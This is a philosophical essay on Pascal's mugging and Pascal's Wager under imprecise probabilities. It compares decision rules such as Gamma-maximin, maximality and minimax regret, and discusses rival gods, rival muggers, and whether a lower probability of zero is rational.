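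A coin toss shows what an agent loses by violating Independence. If the coin lands heads, Pascal will face the threat. If it lands tails, he will have no choice to make and will receive L happy days if the mugger's claim is true and nothing if it is false. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth (L − c)/2 if the claim is true and −c/2 if it is false. A plan to refuse is worth 0 either way, because the possible gain on tails offsets the possible loss on heads. These are the same payoffs as in a promise mugging at half the size, so with the interval above, Gamma-maximin requires Pascal to plan to refuse. If the coin then lands heads, it requires him to pay, even though he has learned nothing about the mugger.

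### Minimax regret and the midpoint

Minimax regret also depends only on differences, so it treats promises and threats alike. If Pascal pays, his expectation falls short of the best available by at most c − lL, at the bottom of the interval. If he refuses, it falls short by at most uL − c, at the top. Minimax regret requires him to pay when the second shortfall is larger:

uL − c > c − lL, or equivalently (l + u)/2 × L > c.

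An agent with a precise credence at the midpoint of the interval would pay under the same condition. The derivation assumes that each option is better for some credences in the interval. If one option is better throughout, an agent would choose it using either minimax regret or the midpoint credence.

*Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) proves an equivalent result for a clinician who must choose between a treatment of known value and one whose value depends on a probability the clinician can only bound. A clinician who knows nothing about the probability acts as if it were 1/2. Duncan also arrives at the midpoint, but does so by treating evenly spaced values in the interval as equally likely and averaging the resulting expectations.

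When l is tiny, the midpoint is about half of u. In Pascal's case, the midpoint is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that probability, refusing has an expected loss of 5 days, so minimax regret requires him to pay. Minimax regret also requires him to pay when the mugger promises 10¹⁵ days, an offer that Gamma-maximin would have him turn down.

| Rule | Promise of 10¹⁵ days | Threat of 10¹⁵ days |
|---|---|---|
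| Expected utility with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ | Refuse | Refuse |
| Gamma-maximin | Refuse | Pay |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | Either | Either |
| Minimax regret | Pay | Pay |

Allowing Pascal to randomize changes little. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) finds that when either of two options could be better, minimax regret always selects a random mixture if one is available. Pascal would pay with a probability of about 90%, which reduces his largest possible shortfall from 1 day to 0.9 days. The probability of paying rises toward 100% as the threat grows.

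The exact threshold also depends on how the agent measures regret. An example in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) compares the options' payoffs in each state first and takes expectations afterward. Paying then has a regret of c if the mugger is lying, and refusing has a regret of L − c if he is honest. The largest expected regret is (1 − l)c for paying and u(L − c) for refusing, so Pascal pays when uL is greater than (1 − l + u)c. For tiny probabilities, this is almost the same as Gamma-maximin's condition for threats, but it applies to promises too.

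Another drawback of minimax regret is that its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives an example with three options, x, y and z. When only two are available, the rule prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. A single mugger's interval can't produce this cycle, because every pairwise comparison uses the same midpoint, but a more complex credal set can.

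### A God who punishes

Duncan finds the same dependence on the upper probability in a version of Pascal's Wager where God punishes non-believers. An agnostic's probability for God's existence ranges from 0 to x. A believer's well-being is f₁ if there is no God. A non-believer's well-being is f₂ if God punishes them and f₃ if there is no God. False belief therefore lowers well-being by f₃ − f₁, and punishment lowers it by f₃ − f₂.

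Belief has a lower expectation of f₁, and non-belief has a lower expectation of f₂x + f₃(1 − x). Gamma-maximin permits non-belief only if the second is at least as high as the first:

x ≤ (f₃ − f₁)/(f₃ − f₂).

Gamma-maximin permits non-belief only if the agnostic's upper probability for God's existence is no greater than the badness of false belief divided by the badness of punishment. If punishment is twice as bad as false belief, the limit is 1/2. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit is 1/1,000. If it is infinitely bad, non-belief has a lower expectation of −∞ for any upper probability above zero, so Gamma-maximin permits it only for someone who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero.

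Neiva assumes that God does not inflict infinite punishment, and concludes that Gamma-maximin gives no clear recommendation when the lower probability is zero, because the answer depends on how these finite amounts compare. In a threat mugging, the mugger chooses one of these amounts, the threatened harm L, which need not be infinite because any L above c/u is enough.

### Rawls's conditions for caution

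A defender of imprecise credences might reply that Gamma-maximin is only appropriate in special circumstances and that a mugging isn't one of them. The philosopher John Rawls took a similar view of the ordinary maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcomes. He argued that people should use it to choose principles of justice for their society if they don't know what position they will hold in it. But he wrote that the rule "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty".

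The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out three conditions that Rawls thought a choice should meet before maximin is rational:

- The chooser has no basis, or only a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
- The option that maximin selects guarantees an acceptable result, and the chooser cares relatively little about doing better than that.
- Every other option could lead to a result that the chooser could not accept.

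Duncan uses these conditions to argue that an agnostic should not rely on maximin to justify non-belief. A religious life in a godless universe is usually tolerable, and non-belief may not guarantee an acceptable result, because God might punish it.

A mugger's threat, however, seems to meet all three of Rawls's conditions. Pascal has no secure basis for estimating the honesty of Operators. Paying guarantees that he loses only one happy day, while refusing could save him that day at most and could cost him 10¹⁵ days. The mugger's promise fits the conditions much less well. Refusing it leaves Pascal no worse off than before, but he cares a great deal about doing better because he values additional happy days without limit. The worst result of paying is the loss of a wallet. Rawls's conditions therefore support Gamma-maximin when it tells Pascal to pay in response to the threat, but not when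 it tells him to refuse the promise.

Pascal could object that he should look at lower expectations instead of worst outcomes. The lower expectation of refusing is −10 days, which is unpleasant but tolerable. That is a reasonable answer to this threat, but the mugger can make a larger threat. If he threatens 10²⁰ days, the lower expectation of refusing is −1,000,000 days, a loss of more than 2,700 years of happy life.

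A better objection is that Rawls had in mind a choice that people make once and can never revisit, whereas muggers can come back. Paying everyone who makes such a threat could lose Pascal everything he owns, and refusing them all could lead to the threatened harm, so neither policy guarantees an acceptable result. Neither then meets Rawls's conditions, and Pascal has a reason to give up Gamma-maximin for threats. But he would need another rule for them, and he could no longer cite Gamma-maximin as a general defense against muggers.

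Pascal might also say he has good reason to think the mugger is lying. If so, he should lower u, which would help him under any of the rules. But this would not show that Gamma-maximin is the wrong rule for threats, because Rawls later gave the lack of secure probabilities only a minor role and treated the other two conditions as crucial.

### Changing the baseline

The asymmetry between promise and threat muggings, as defined here, reflects a difference in outcomes and not just in wording. If Pascal refuses a real Operator's promise, his life goes on as before, but if he refuses a real Operator's threat, he loses 10¹⁵ days. Other offers can have the same outcomes as threats. If the victims of a disaster will die unless someone pays, a mugger who offers to rescue them for five dollars presents the same outcomes as Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to cause the disaster.

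Even so, the difference does not seem to justify a different choice. Suppose Pascal learns that, if the mugger is a real Operator, a second Operator will give Pascal 10¹⁵ happy days whether or not he pays. This gift turns the threat into a promise, and Gamma-maximin now requires Pascal to refuse. A mugger can also turn a promise into a threat by adding that, if he is a real Operator, a plague is about to take away as many days as he is offering, whether or not Pascal pays. Pascal may find the longer story less likely, but any upper probability above zero is enough if the numbers are large enough.

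A designer might try to remove the problem by changing how the agent measures utility. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A mugger threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine hands over a tiny amount of resources, and a probability as small as 10⁻¹² could be enough to make it comply. The paper suggests that the machine might alter its own utility function so that complying no longer maximizes utility. A machine that used Gamma-maximin would be more vulnerable to the threat, because it would comply even if only the top of its probability interval reached 10⁻¹².

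A less drastic change is to measure each option against a default in every state. If the default is refusing, then refusing always scores 0 and paying scores pL − c, whether the mugger makes a promise or a threat. Gamma-maximin then requires paying only when lL is greater than c, so Pascal refuses in both cases. This amounts to using maximality and refusing whenever it permits both options. The change would not affect an agent with a precise credence, because it preserves the differences between options.

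But the result depends on the default. If the default is paying, refusing scores c − pL, which is about −9 days at the top of Pascal's interval. Gamma-maximin then requires him to pay whether the mugger makes a promise or a threat. Minimax regret needs no default because it measures each option against the best one available, but it also requires Pascal to pay. Puppe and Schlag discuss a related rule, maximin joy, which measures each option against the worst one available. If Pascal applies it to expectations, paying and refusing rank equally, because each is the worse option somewhere in his interval and so has a minimum score of 0.

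Refusing seems like the natural default because Pascal can refuse by doing nothing. The mugger can get around this by taking the wallet first and threatening harm if Pascal takes it back. Doing nothing now means paying, and an agent that measures its options against doing nothing will let the mugger keep the wallet. A designer could instead define the default as the agent ending up with its property, whoever holds it now.

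That would stop this trick, but the agent would also refuse some demands that it should accept. Suppose a robber points what may be a loaded gun, and the agent's probability that the robber will fire if it refuses ranges from 0 to 90%. Relative to keeping the wallet, handing it over has a lower expectation of −1 day, so the agent refuses, however much it values its life. Under Gamma-maximin with its original utilities, the agent would have handed over the wallet.

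## Pascal's wager with a vague credence, and rival gods

Several years before Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, philosophers were debating whether an imprecise credence defeats Pascal's Wager. The Wager resembles a promise mugging with an infinite reward. In the table, f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers. Wagering for God means living in a way that encourages belief, since few people can believe at will.

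| Option | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Do not wager | f₂ | f₃ |

With a precise credence p above zero, wagering has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p)f₁, which is infinite. Not wagering has an expected utility of pf₂ + (1 − p)f₃, which is finite. Pascal therefore doesn't need to know how likely God is to exist. If f₁ is −c and both f₂ and f₃ are 0, the table describes a promise mugging in which V is infinite.

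### An agnostic whose interval includes zero

Hájek (2000), in *Objecting Vaguely to Pascal's Wager*, considers an agnostic whose credence in God ranges from 0 to some positive number x. Wagering has a finite expectation, f₁, under the credence function that assigns zero and an infinite expectation under every other function. The set of expectations is therefore {f₁, ∞}.

If a religious life in a godless world is at least as good as a secular one (f₁ ≥ f₃), Hájek grants that Pascal wins. If f₁ < f₃, the probability function that assigns zero to God's existence favors not wagering, while all the others favor wagering, and Hájek concludes that rationality does not require belief. Pascal wanted his conclusion to hold for everyone with a positive credence in God. Hájek suggests treating the functions in one person's credal set like the opinions of different people, one of whom is a strict atheist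 to whom Pascal's argument does not apply.

This reasoning relies on a permissive rule, and Duncan replied in 2003 that other rules still favor belief. Under minimax regret, the maximum regret is f₃ − f₁ for wagering and infinite for not wagering. Under the Hurwicz rule, any positive weight on the upper expectation makes the value of wagering infinite. Neither result depends on the size of x, so an upper probability of one in a trillion is enough. Only Gamma-maximin, which ignores upper expectations, posed a difficulty for Duncan's argument.

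Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, accepts that the Wager fails for an agnostic whose interval includes zero, but argues that no rational agent has such an interval for a contingent claim (one that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false). A rational agnostic's credence might range from 0 to 1/100, excluding 0, and every credence function in that set favors wagering. She concludes that imprecision doesn't affect whether the Wager succeeds for rational agents. Hájek and Jackson note that philosophers of religion commonly think God exists necessarily or not at all, in which case her argument would not apply to God's existence. It would still apply to the mugger's claimed powers, which are clearly contingent.

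Even so, if the set of probabilities excludes zero but comes arbitrarily close to it, an infinite prize compels payment and a finite prize does not. Suppose the probability that the mugger is honest can take any value up to 10⁻¹⁴ except zero. For any finite prize V, some functions in this set assign a probability below c/V and so favor refusing, which means that Maximality permits refusal. The expectation of paying also comes arbitrarily close to −c, so an agent that compares these limits under Gamma-maximin refuses.

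### Five rules and two intervals

Neiva works out what five rules require for an interval from a to b, where a is above zero and b is below one, and for an interval from 0 to b. Two of the rules are new here. Maximax chooses the option with the highest upper expectation. Interval dominance rejects an option only if some alternative's lower expectation exceeds the option's upper expectation. This is essentially the whole-interval comparison that Duncan criticized with his lottery ticket example.

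| Rule | Credence from a to b | Credence from 0 to b |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Wager | Wager if f₁ is above the lower of f₃ and f₂b + f₃(1 − b); do not wager if it is below |
| Maximax | Wager | Wager |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | Wager | Wager if f₁ is above f₃; otherwise either |
| Interval dominance | Wager | Wager if f₁ is above the higher of f₃ and f₂b + f₃(1 − b); otherwise either |

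When the credence interval excludes zero, wagering has infinite expected value under every credence function, so all the decision rules require it. When the interval includes zero, only maximax requires wagering regardless of the finite values. The other rules require a comparison between religious and secular lives, which Pascal's argument was supposed to make unnecessary and which Neiva regards as partly an empirical question.

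With the mugger's payoffs in the table and an interval that includes zero, each rule gives the same verdict for an infinite prize as for a large finite one. An infinite prize therefore gives the mugger no further advantage over an agent whose lower probability is zero. It helps him only when every probability function in the agent's set assigns a positive probability to his keeping his promise, because then he no longer has to work out how much to offer.

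### Zero times infinity

The right-hand column depends on the convention that 0 × ∞ = 0. On the extended real number line, which includes ∞, any positive number times ∞ is ∞. Ordinary arithmetic leaves 0 × ∞ undefined, so Neiva borrows the convention from measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability. The convention is sensible because it means that an outcome with zero probability adds nothing to an option's value, however good the outcome is.

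The convention also creates a sudden jump, because p × ∞ is infinite for every positive p but 0 when p is zero. Hájek and Jackson explain that this conflicts with continuity, an axiom of standard expected utility theory. If you prefer salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing, continuity requires some gamble between salvation and nothing that you value at exactly $1. No such gamble exists if salvation has infinite utility, because any positive chance of it is worth more than $1 and a zero chance is worth less.

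Without the convention, wagering would have no expectation under the function at zero. Maximality, as defined earlier, would permit not wagering, because wagering would not be better under every function. E-admissibility would forbid not wagering, because it would not be at least as good under any function. The two rules would therefore disagree, although they agree on every two-option menu when all the expectations exist. So Hájek's objection needs both an interval that includes zero and a decision about how to multiply zero by infinity.

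### Tossing a coin instead of wagering

Even if an agent's credence interval excludes zero, Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow. Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) develops an objection from Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. Suppose you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering outright. The same is true if you wager only if a die lands on six, or only if you see a meteor tunnel through a mountain.

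Philosophers call such plans mixed strategies. Hájek argues that almost anything counts as one. If you go for a beer, there is some chance you will end up wagering for God anyway, so going for a beer also has infinite expected utility. Pascal's premises then give no reason to prefer wagering to going for a beer.

The same holds for an interval, because the calculation gives the same answer for every positive p. If the probability that God exists ranges from a to b, the coin toss and outright wagering both have infinite expectations under every probability function in that range. Neiva shows that all five rules therefore permit the coin toss.

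Suppose the interval includes zero and a secular life is better in a godless world. A plan that leads to wagering with positive probability q has an infinite expectation for every positive p, and an expectation of qf₁ + (1 − q)f₃ when p is zero. This second value rises as q falls, so a plan with a smaller positive q is better when p is zero and no worse otherwise. Troffaes and Bradley recommend discarding any option that another beats in this way. An agent with every mixed strategy available would have to discard every plan with any chance of wagering, including outright wagering, since there is always a plan with a smaller positive chance. Strangely, this leaves only not wagering, the one option with a finite expectation under every probability function.

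George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing the option most likely to win the prize. Neiva objects that an agent with an interval has no principled way to choose between the lower probability, the upper probability and the midpoint. But the agent doesn't have to pick one, because outright wagering is more likely to win than the coin toss under every probability function that gives God a positive probability. If that probability is p, outright wagering wins salvation with probability p and the coin toss wins it with probability p/2. The tie-break has a problem only if the agent compares the two intervals as wholes. Its main drawback is that it adds a new principle to Pascal's argument.

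### Larger infinities and finite salvation

Neiva has more confidence in two repairs that change the value of salvation. One uses John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers such as ω and follow the usual rules of arithmetic. Half of ω is less than ω, so a 50% chance of salvation is worth less than certain salvation. Chen and Rubio (2020) prove in *Surreal Decisions* that surreal utilities can represent the preferences of an agent that satisfies adapted versions of the standard axioms.

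If salvation has the infinite value ω, wagering outright has a higher expectation than any mixed strategy under every probability function that gives God a positive real probability. Gamma-maximin, maximax, maximality and E-admissibility therefore all require wagering outright when the interval for God's probability excludes zero. Interval dominance may not, because it rules out an option only when that option's upper expectation is below another's lower expectation. If God's probability ranges from 10% to 70%, wagering only if a fair coin lands heads has an upper expectation of about 0.35ω, which is above the lower expectation of about 0.1ω for wagering outright.

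Surreal numbers also need no special convention for multiplying zero by an infinite value, because 0 × ω = 0 follows from the rules of arithmetic. But the Wager still fails when the interval includes zero, since the comparison there is still between f₁ and f₃. Surreal numbers allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. At a probability of 1/ω, a reward of ω adds only 1 to an option's expected utility.

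Hájek objects to this repair on theological grounds. Pascal held that adding one to infinity adds nothing, and regarded salvation as the best thing possible. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, so another god could offer something better than salvation. Chen and Rubio are less troubled by this, and doubt that it is rational to be indifferent between salvation and salvation plus an apple.

The other repair gives salvation a finite value. In Neiva's example, salvation is worth 20, and not wagering is worth 1 if God exists. If God doesn't exist, wagering and not wagering are each worth 5. The probability that God exists ranges from 0.1 to 0.7.

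| Option | Expectation at 0.1 | Expectation at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5.55 | 8.85 |
| Do not wager | 4.6 | 2.2 |

Neiva gives 5.5 for the lower expectation of the coin toss, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Wagering is best at every credence in the interval, so every rule except interval dominance requires it. Interval dominance also permits the coin toss, because the coin toss's upper expectation (8.85) is greater than wagering's lower expectation (6.5).

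A finite reward could still be large enough for Pascal's purposes. Hájek and Jackson point out that the Wager has a finite audience, so there is a smallest positive probability that anyone in it assigns to God's existence. A reward large enough for that person is large enough for everyone else. With intervals, the reward must be large enough for the person with the smallest lower probability. But if anyone's lower probability is zero and wagering would leave that person worse off if God doesn't exist, maximality won't require them to wager for any finite reward.

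### Gods who reward doubt

Pascal's table also leaves out every other god. In the eighteenth century, Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, notes that adding a god who saves only Muslims still leaves someone who rejects all religion with a finite expectation. But if there is a god who saves only non-believers, with a probability above zero and an infinite reward, non-belief has an infinite expected utility too. If the credence intervals for each god exclude zero, belief and non-belief both have infinite expectations under every probability function, so every rule permits both.

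Duncan thinks this victory is too easy. Suppose an urn contains a million marbles, only one of which is white. One ticket wins infinite happiness if you draw a black marble, and another wins it if you draw the white one. The tickets have the same expected utility, but the first is obviously better. Duncan therefore replaces the infinite reward with an arbitrarily large finite number H. Christian belief then has a higher expected utility than non-belief when

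p_C − p_S > f/H,

where p_C is the probability of a god who saves only Christians, p_S is the probability of a god who saves only non-believers, and f is what belief costs in expected worldly utility. As H grows, f/H approaches zero, and the choice comes down to which god is more likely. Probabilities of 0.00002 for the Christian god and 0.00001 for the skeptic's god would be enough to require belief.

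Duncan doubts that anyone can tell which god is more likely. Scripture provides at least weak evidence for the god who saves Christians. But if a good god left people without sufficient evidence, Duncan finds it less implausible that this god would reward them for respecting the lack of evidence than for believing anyway. He concludes that the Wager is indeterminate, because nobody can weigh these considerations finely enough to detect a difference of a thousandth of a percentage point.

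An agent with precise credences can't easily accept this conclusion. It must consider one god more likely than the other or both exactly equally likely, and any difference determines what the agent should do once H is large enough. Duncan's conclusion fits an imprecise agent better. If some functions in its credal set favor the Christian god and others favor the skeptic's god, maximality permits either belief or non-belief for a large enough H.

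An example from Chen and Rubio shows how the rules can differ. Zeus saves his followers and damns everyone else, Athena saves everyone, and Apollo saves atheists and damns everyone else. Salvation is worth ω, damnation −ω, and an ordinary life with no gods 100. Chen and Rubio calculate the value of each option for two agents with precise credences. The first gives Zeus, Athena, Apollo and atheism probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the second gives them 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%.

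| Option | First set of credences | Second set of credences |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | 0.7ω + 10 | 0.1ω + 50 |
| Be an atheist | −0.1ω + 10 | 0.3ω + 50 |

Chen and Rubio conclude that the Wager doesn't let an agent ignore the evidence, because the best option depends on the agent's credences. Suppose that a single agent's credal set contains both of these functions and every mixture of them. Maximality permits both following Zeus and atheism. Gamma-maximin requires following Zeus, because the lower expectation is 0.1ω + 50 for following Zeus and −0.1ω + 10 for atheism.

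### An unseen mugger who rewards refusal

The finite counterpart of the skeptic's god is an unseen mugger who will reward Pascal for refusing to pay. Let p be the probability that the mugger in the alley will keep his promise, and let q be the probability that this rival exists. Suppose both rewards are worth V. Paying has an expected utility of pV − c and refusing has an expected utility of qV, so the difference is

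(p − q)V − c.

If Pascal has precise credences and p equals q, the two expected rewards cancel. Paying is then worse by c, so he keeps his wallet however large V is. As Yudkowsky saw, this works only if p and q are exactly equal. If p is 10⁻¹⁶ and q is 1% lower, Pascal must pay whenever the mugger promises more than 10¹⁸ days. If q is slightly higher than p, he refuses, but for a large enough V he should also spend everything he has looking for muggers to refuse.

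Now suppose that p ranges from l to u and q ranges from r to v, and that the two can vary independently. The difference is smallest when p is l and q is v, and largest when p is u and q is r. Maximality and E-admissibility require Pascal to pay only if

(l − v)V > c.

If v is at least l, this never happens, whatever the mugger promises. Adding a rival therefore improves the defense, because the lower probability no longer has to be zero. Suppose both intervals run from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴. Without a rival, a promise of 10²¹ days required Pascal to pay. With one, the expected result of paying ranges from a loss of about 10 million days to a gain of about 10 million, so Pascal may refuse.

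Maximality also permits Pascal to pay whenever (u − r)V is at least c, so if u is greater than r, a large enough promise makes paying permissible. A rival can remove the obligation to pay, but it can't make paying a mistake unless Pascal knows more about how the two probabilities are related.

The intervals alone do not contain this information. Suppose p and q have the same intervals as before but are equal under every function in the credal set. The rewards then cancel, and every rule except interval dominance requires Pascal to refuse. If instead p is 1% higher than q under every function, the same rules require him to pay once the promise is large enough, because l is above zero. An agent that wants the rival to protect it has to decide which probabilities can vary independently, much as Duncan's lottery player did.

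Gamma-maximin does not need this information, since it finds the lowest expectation of each option separately. When both muggers make promises, it requires paying only if (l − r)V is greater than c. When they make threats, the upper probabilities matter instead. Suppose the mugger threatens a harm of L if Pascal refuses, and the rival will inflict the same harm if he pays. Refusing has a lower expectation of −uL and paying has a lower expectation of −c − vL. Gamma-maximin therefore requires Pascal to pay only if

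(u − v)L > c.

In the earlier threat of 10¹⁵ days, u was 10⁻¹⁴ and Gamma-maximin required Pascal to pay. If v is also 10⁻¹⁴, the lower expectation is −10 days for refusing and −11 for paying, so he refuses. But if v is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, the lower expectation of paying rises to −9 days, so he pays. An agent using Gamma-maximin is as sensitive to a small difference between two upper probabilities as a precise agent is to a small difference between two credences.

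### Whether the rival is as likely as the mugger

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that the remote benefits of paying the mugger and of refusing cancel out. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal offers the mugger a range of probabilities. The mugger accepts a range but asks for a lower end above zero. A stranger then points out that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal just as many days of bliss because he declined. Pascal had overlooked remote benefits of refusing that are similar to the one the mugger promised for paying.

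Hiller and Hasan recommend ignoring a remote possibility only when the alternative action carries an equally likely possibility of the same value. They think the mugger's offer meets this condition, since Pascal has no reason to expect more from the strange things that might follow paying than from those that might follow refusing. Their Pascal still counts other small probabilities. He considers the slight risk that driving his car will make climate change worse, because driving is more likely to do harm than good, and he steps away from the mugger because doing so lowers his chance of being attacked.

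One objection is that the mugger has made a promise and the rival has not, and a promise is usually some evidence that the person will deliver. Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's request undermines his promise. An ordinary swindler would need a wallet but someone with nearly unlimited powers hardly would, so by Bayes' rule the request makes the claimed powers less likely.

This is a good reason to lower p, but it does not show that p equals q. Evidence against such powers may count against the rival too, and whether the two cancel depends on the remaining difference between them. Having no reason to think one side more likely is also different from having a reason to think them equally likely. Someone who holds imprecise credences because the evidence supports no particular number should be slow to accept that it supports exact equality.

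An example from James Joyce, which Mogensen (2019) discusses in *Maximal cluelessness*, shows what would justify assigning equal probabilities. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn. For every coin biased toward one side, the urn contains another biased equally toward the other side. You know nothing about the drawn coin's bias, but you should still give each side a probability of exactly 1/2 because you know how the coins are paired. Hiller and Hasan need possible muggers and possible rivals to be paired in the same way, but nobody has established that they are.

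Mogensen's main example shows how two sides can fail to cancel out even when nobody knows which is better, though he does not discuss muggers. A donor chooses between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges special experiences for seriously ill children. Saving children's lives might increase the population or, if parents respond by having fewer children, reduce it. A larger population might bring more innovation or more environmental damage. Any of these changes could slightly alter the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

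The donor has specific reasons on both sides of these questions and no clear way to weigh them. Mogensen thinks a rational donor's credal set should therefore contain some functions that favor bed nets and some that favor wishes. He admits he cannot prove this and relies partly on intuition. If he is right, maximality does not require the donor to choose bed nets.

The mugger's case has less evidence than this, but it does include a promise, a suspicious request and a person who is actually present. None of these has an obvious counterpart on the rival's side. So although having less evidence might seem to make symmetry more plausible, letting p and q vary independently seems more faithful to the evidence than setting them equal, and it also leaves Pascal free to pay.

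An agent that lets remote rivals vary in this way has a further problem, because rivals can appear in any decision. Suppose a medicine will certainly give Pascal 10 more happy days. Some being might take 10²¹ days away from anyone who takes the medicine, and Pascal's upper probability for this is 10⁻¹⁴. At that probability, the expected loss is 10 million days, so maximality permits him to refuse the medicine. If he replies that an equally likely being punishes people who refuse medicine, he is relying on the exact symmetry that he was unwilling to assume about the mugger.

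## A mugger who raises the stakes: should the lower probability be zero or shrink?

If Pascal refuses an offer, the mugger can make a larger one. When Pascal's lower probability l is positive and fixed, every rule requires him to pay once the promise exceeds c/l. To keep refusing, he can either set l at zero, so that no promise is large enough, or lower l each time the mugger raises the offer.

### The case for a lower probability of zero

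One argument for setting the lower probability at zero appeals to people's behavior. In a passage that Duncan quotes, Hájek suggests that an agnostic's interval from 0 to x could simply reflect the claims she accepts, such as the claim that the probability of God's existence could be as low as 0. It could also reflect the bets she makes. She pays nothing for a ticket worth $1 if God exists, and she won't sell one for less than $x. By this test, anyone who would pay nothing for the mugger's promise, whatever its size, has a lower probability of zero. Duncan replies that this shows only that some people have such intervals, not that having them is rational.

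Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, offers a reason why rounding a small probability down to zero might be justified. A small probability can be a known chance within a model, such as the 1-in-38 chance that a fair roulette wheel lands on 12. It can also express doubt about which model is correct. The probability that the mugger is telling the truth is of the second kind, because nobody has a model in which one mugger in a billion tells the truth.

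Clatterbuck argues that evidence about models has a limited resolution. Someone who measures a board with a ruler marked only in centimeters may know that it is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, a person's evidence about the mugger may not distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹² from zero, and Clatterbuck concludes that the person may then treat the probability as zero when deciding what to do. This proposal is narrower than ignoring all small probabilities, because it does not apply to known chances.

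The argument gives Pascal a reason to let his interval reach zero, but it is less clear why he should act on that value. Evidence that cannot distinguish 10⁻¹² from zero probably cannot distinguish it from 10⁻¹¹ either. Clatterbuck's answer draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss, who holds that an agent may adopt any function in its credal set when making a decision, and may choose it for practical reasons. Pascal may therefore act on a function that assigns zero, if his set contains one.

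Clatterbuck also discusses an argument from Nicholas Smith, who compares decisions to carpentry. A plan may call for a board 10.5 cm wide and allow an error of 2 mm, because the building will be just as good. Smith thinks decision theory should allow some error too. But the amount of harmless error depends on the task. The difference between a probability of zero and one of 10⁻¹² hardly matters to most decisions, but when the prize is 10¹⁸ days, that difference is worth a million days in expectation. The mugger can always choose a prize large enough to make the error matter.

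Zero may also be too easy to include in the interval. Clatterbuck notes that deterministic models assign probability zero to many events, so anyone who takes such models seriously will often have zero in the interval. If an agent is always allowed to act on any probability function in its set, it can then round small probabilities down to zero almost whenever it likes.

### Evidence cannot raise a zero

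Duncan's main objection to a lower probability of zero is that it is dogmatic. Under conditioning, the standard rule for learning, an agent replaces its probability for a claim with its probability for the claim given the new evidence. An imprecise agent does this separately for each function in its credal set. Conditioning multiplies the odds of the claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A function that assigns the claim zero will therefore still assign it zero after conditioning, whatever the ratio.

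Duncan is not a believer, but he can imagine experiences that would change his mind, such as a booming voice from above followed by the parting of a sea in front of many witnesses with cameras, or by a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture written across the sky. If someone's credence interval starts at zero, it will still start at zero after all these experiences.

Suppose Pascal's interval for the mugger's honesty runs from 0 to 10⁻¹⁴, and the mugger performs a feat that is 10²⁰ times as likely if he is honest. At the top of the interval, the odds rise from about 10⁻¹⁴ to about 10⁶, a probability of roughly 99.9999%. At the bottom, the probability remains zero. Gamma-maximin therefore still requires Pascal to refuse, even if the mugger now offers just two happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. Maximality and E-admissibility permit him to accept but don't require it.

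Neiva adds that evidence can leave such an agent more uncertain than before, as it does here, because the upper probability can rise while the lower one stays at zero. If the interval ever narrows to a single number, that number has to be zero, and Neiva sees no good reason to rule out every other number before the inquiry begins.

Duncan also asks whether it could be rational to refuse a ticket that costs a penny and pays $100 million if God exists. For someone who values each dollar equally, any lower probability above 10⁻¹⁰ would make the ticket worth buying. If the lower probability is zero, Gamma-maximin requires refusing the ticket, even for a larger prize. The objection has less force against the permissive rules, which allow the purchase as long as the upper probability is at least 10⁻¹⁰.

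A defender could reply that the zero is meant to make Pascal refuse enormous prizes at tiny odds, and that Duncan's ticket is a promise mugging with an honest bookmaker. That reply is consistent, but it makes the defense look too broad. Pascal wanted a reason to distrust a stranger in an alley, and he has adopted a policy of never spending a penny on any claim whose probability interval reaches zero.

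### Whether rationality forbids zero

Regularity reserves probability zero for impossible claims. The mugger's story is possible, so regularity would forbid Pascal's zero. Rinard defends such a requirement for credal sets. As Neiva states it, every function in a rational agent's set must give a contingent claim a higher probability than a contradiction and a lower one than a tautology (a logical truth).

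*Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) uses two urns to show why one might accept this. One urn contains only green marbles, and you know nothing about the colors in the other. You should clearly be more confident of drawing green from the first than from the second. If every probability function must agree with that comparison, none can give a probability of 1 to drawing green from the second urn, so your interval for it cannot run all the way from 0 to 1. Similarly, if Pascal is clearly more confident in the mugger's story than in a contradiction, none of his functions can give the story probability zero.

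Rinard also mentions a related argument from Miriam Schoenfield. If one claim entails another but not the reverse, someone with no empirical evidence should be more confident in the weaker claim. The claim that the mugger will deliver at least 10¹⁶ days is weaker than the claim that he will deliver 10¹⁸, but a function that gives both claims probability zero treats them as equally likely.

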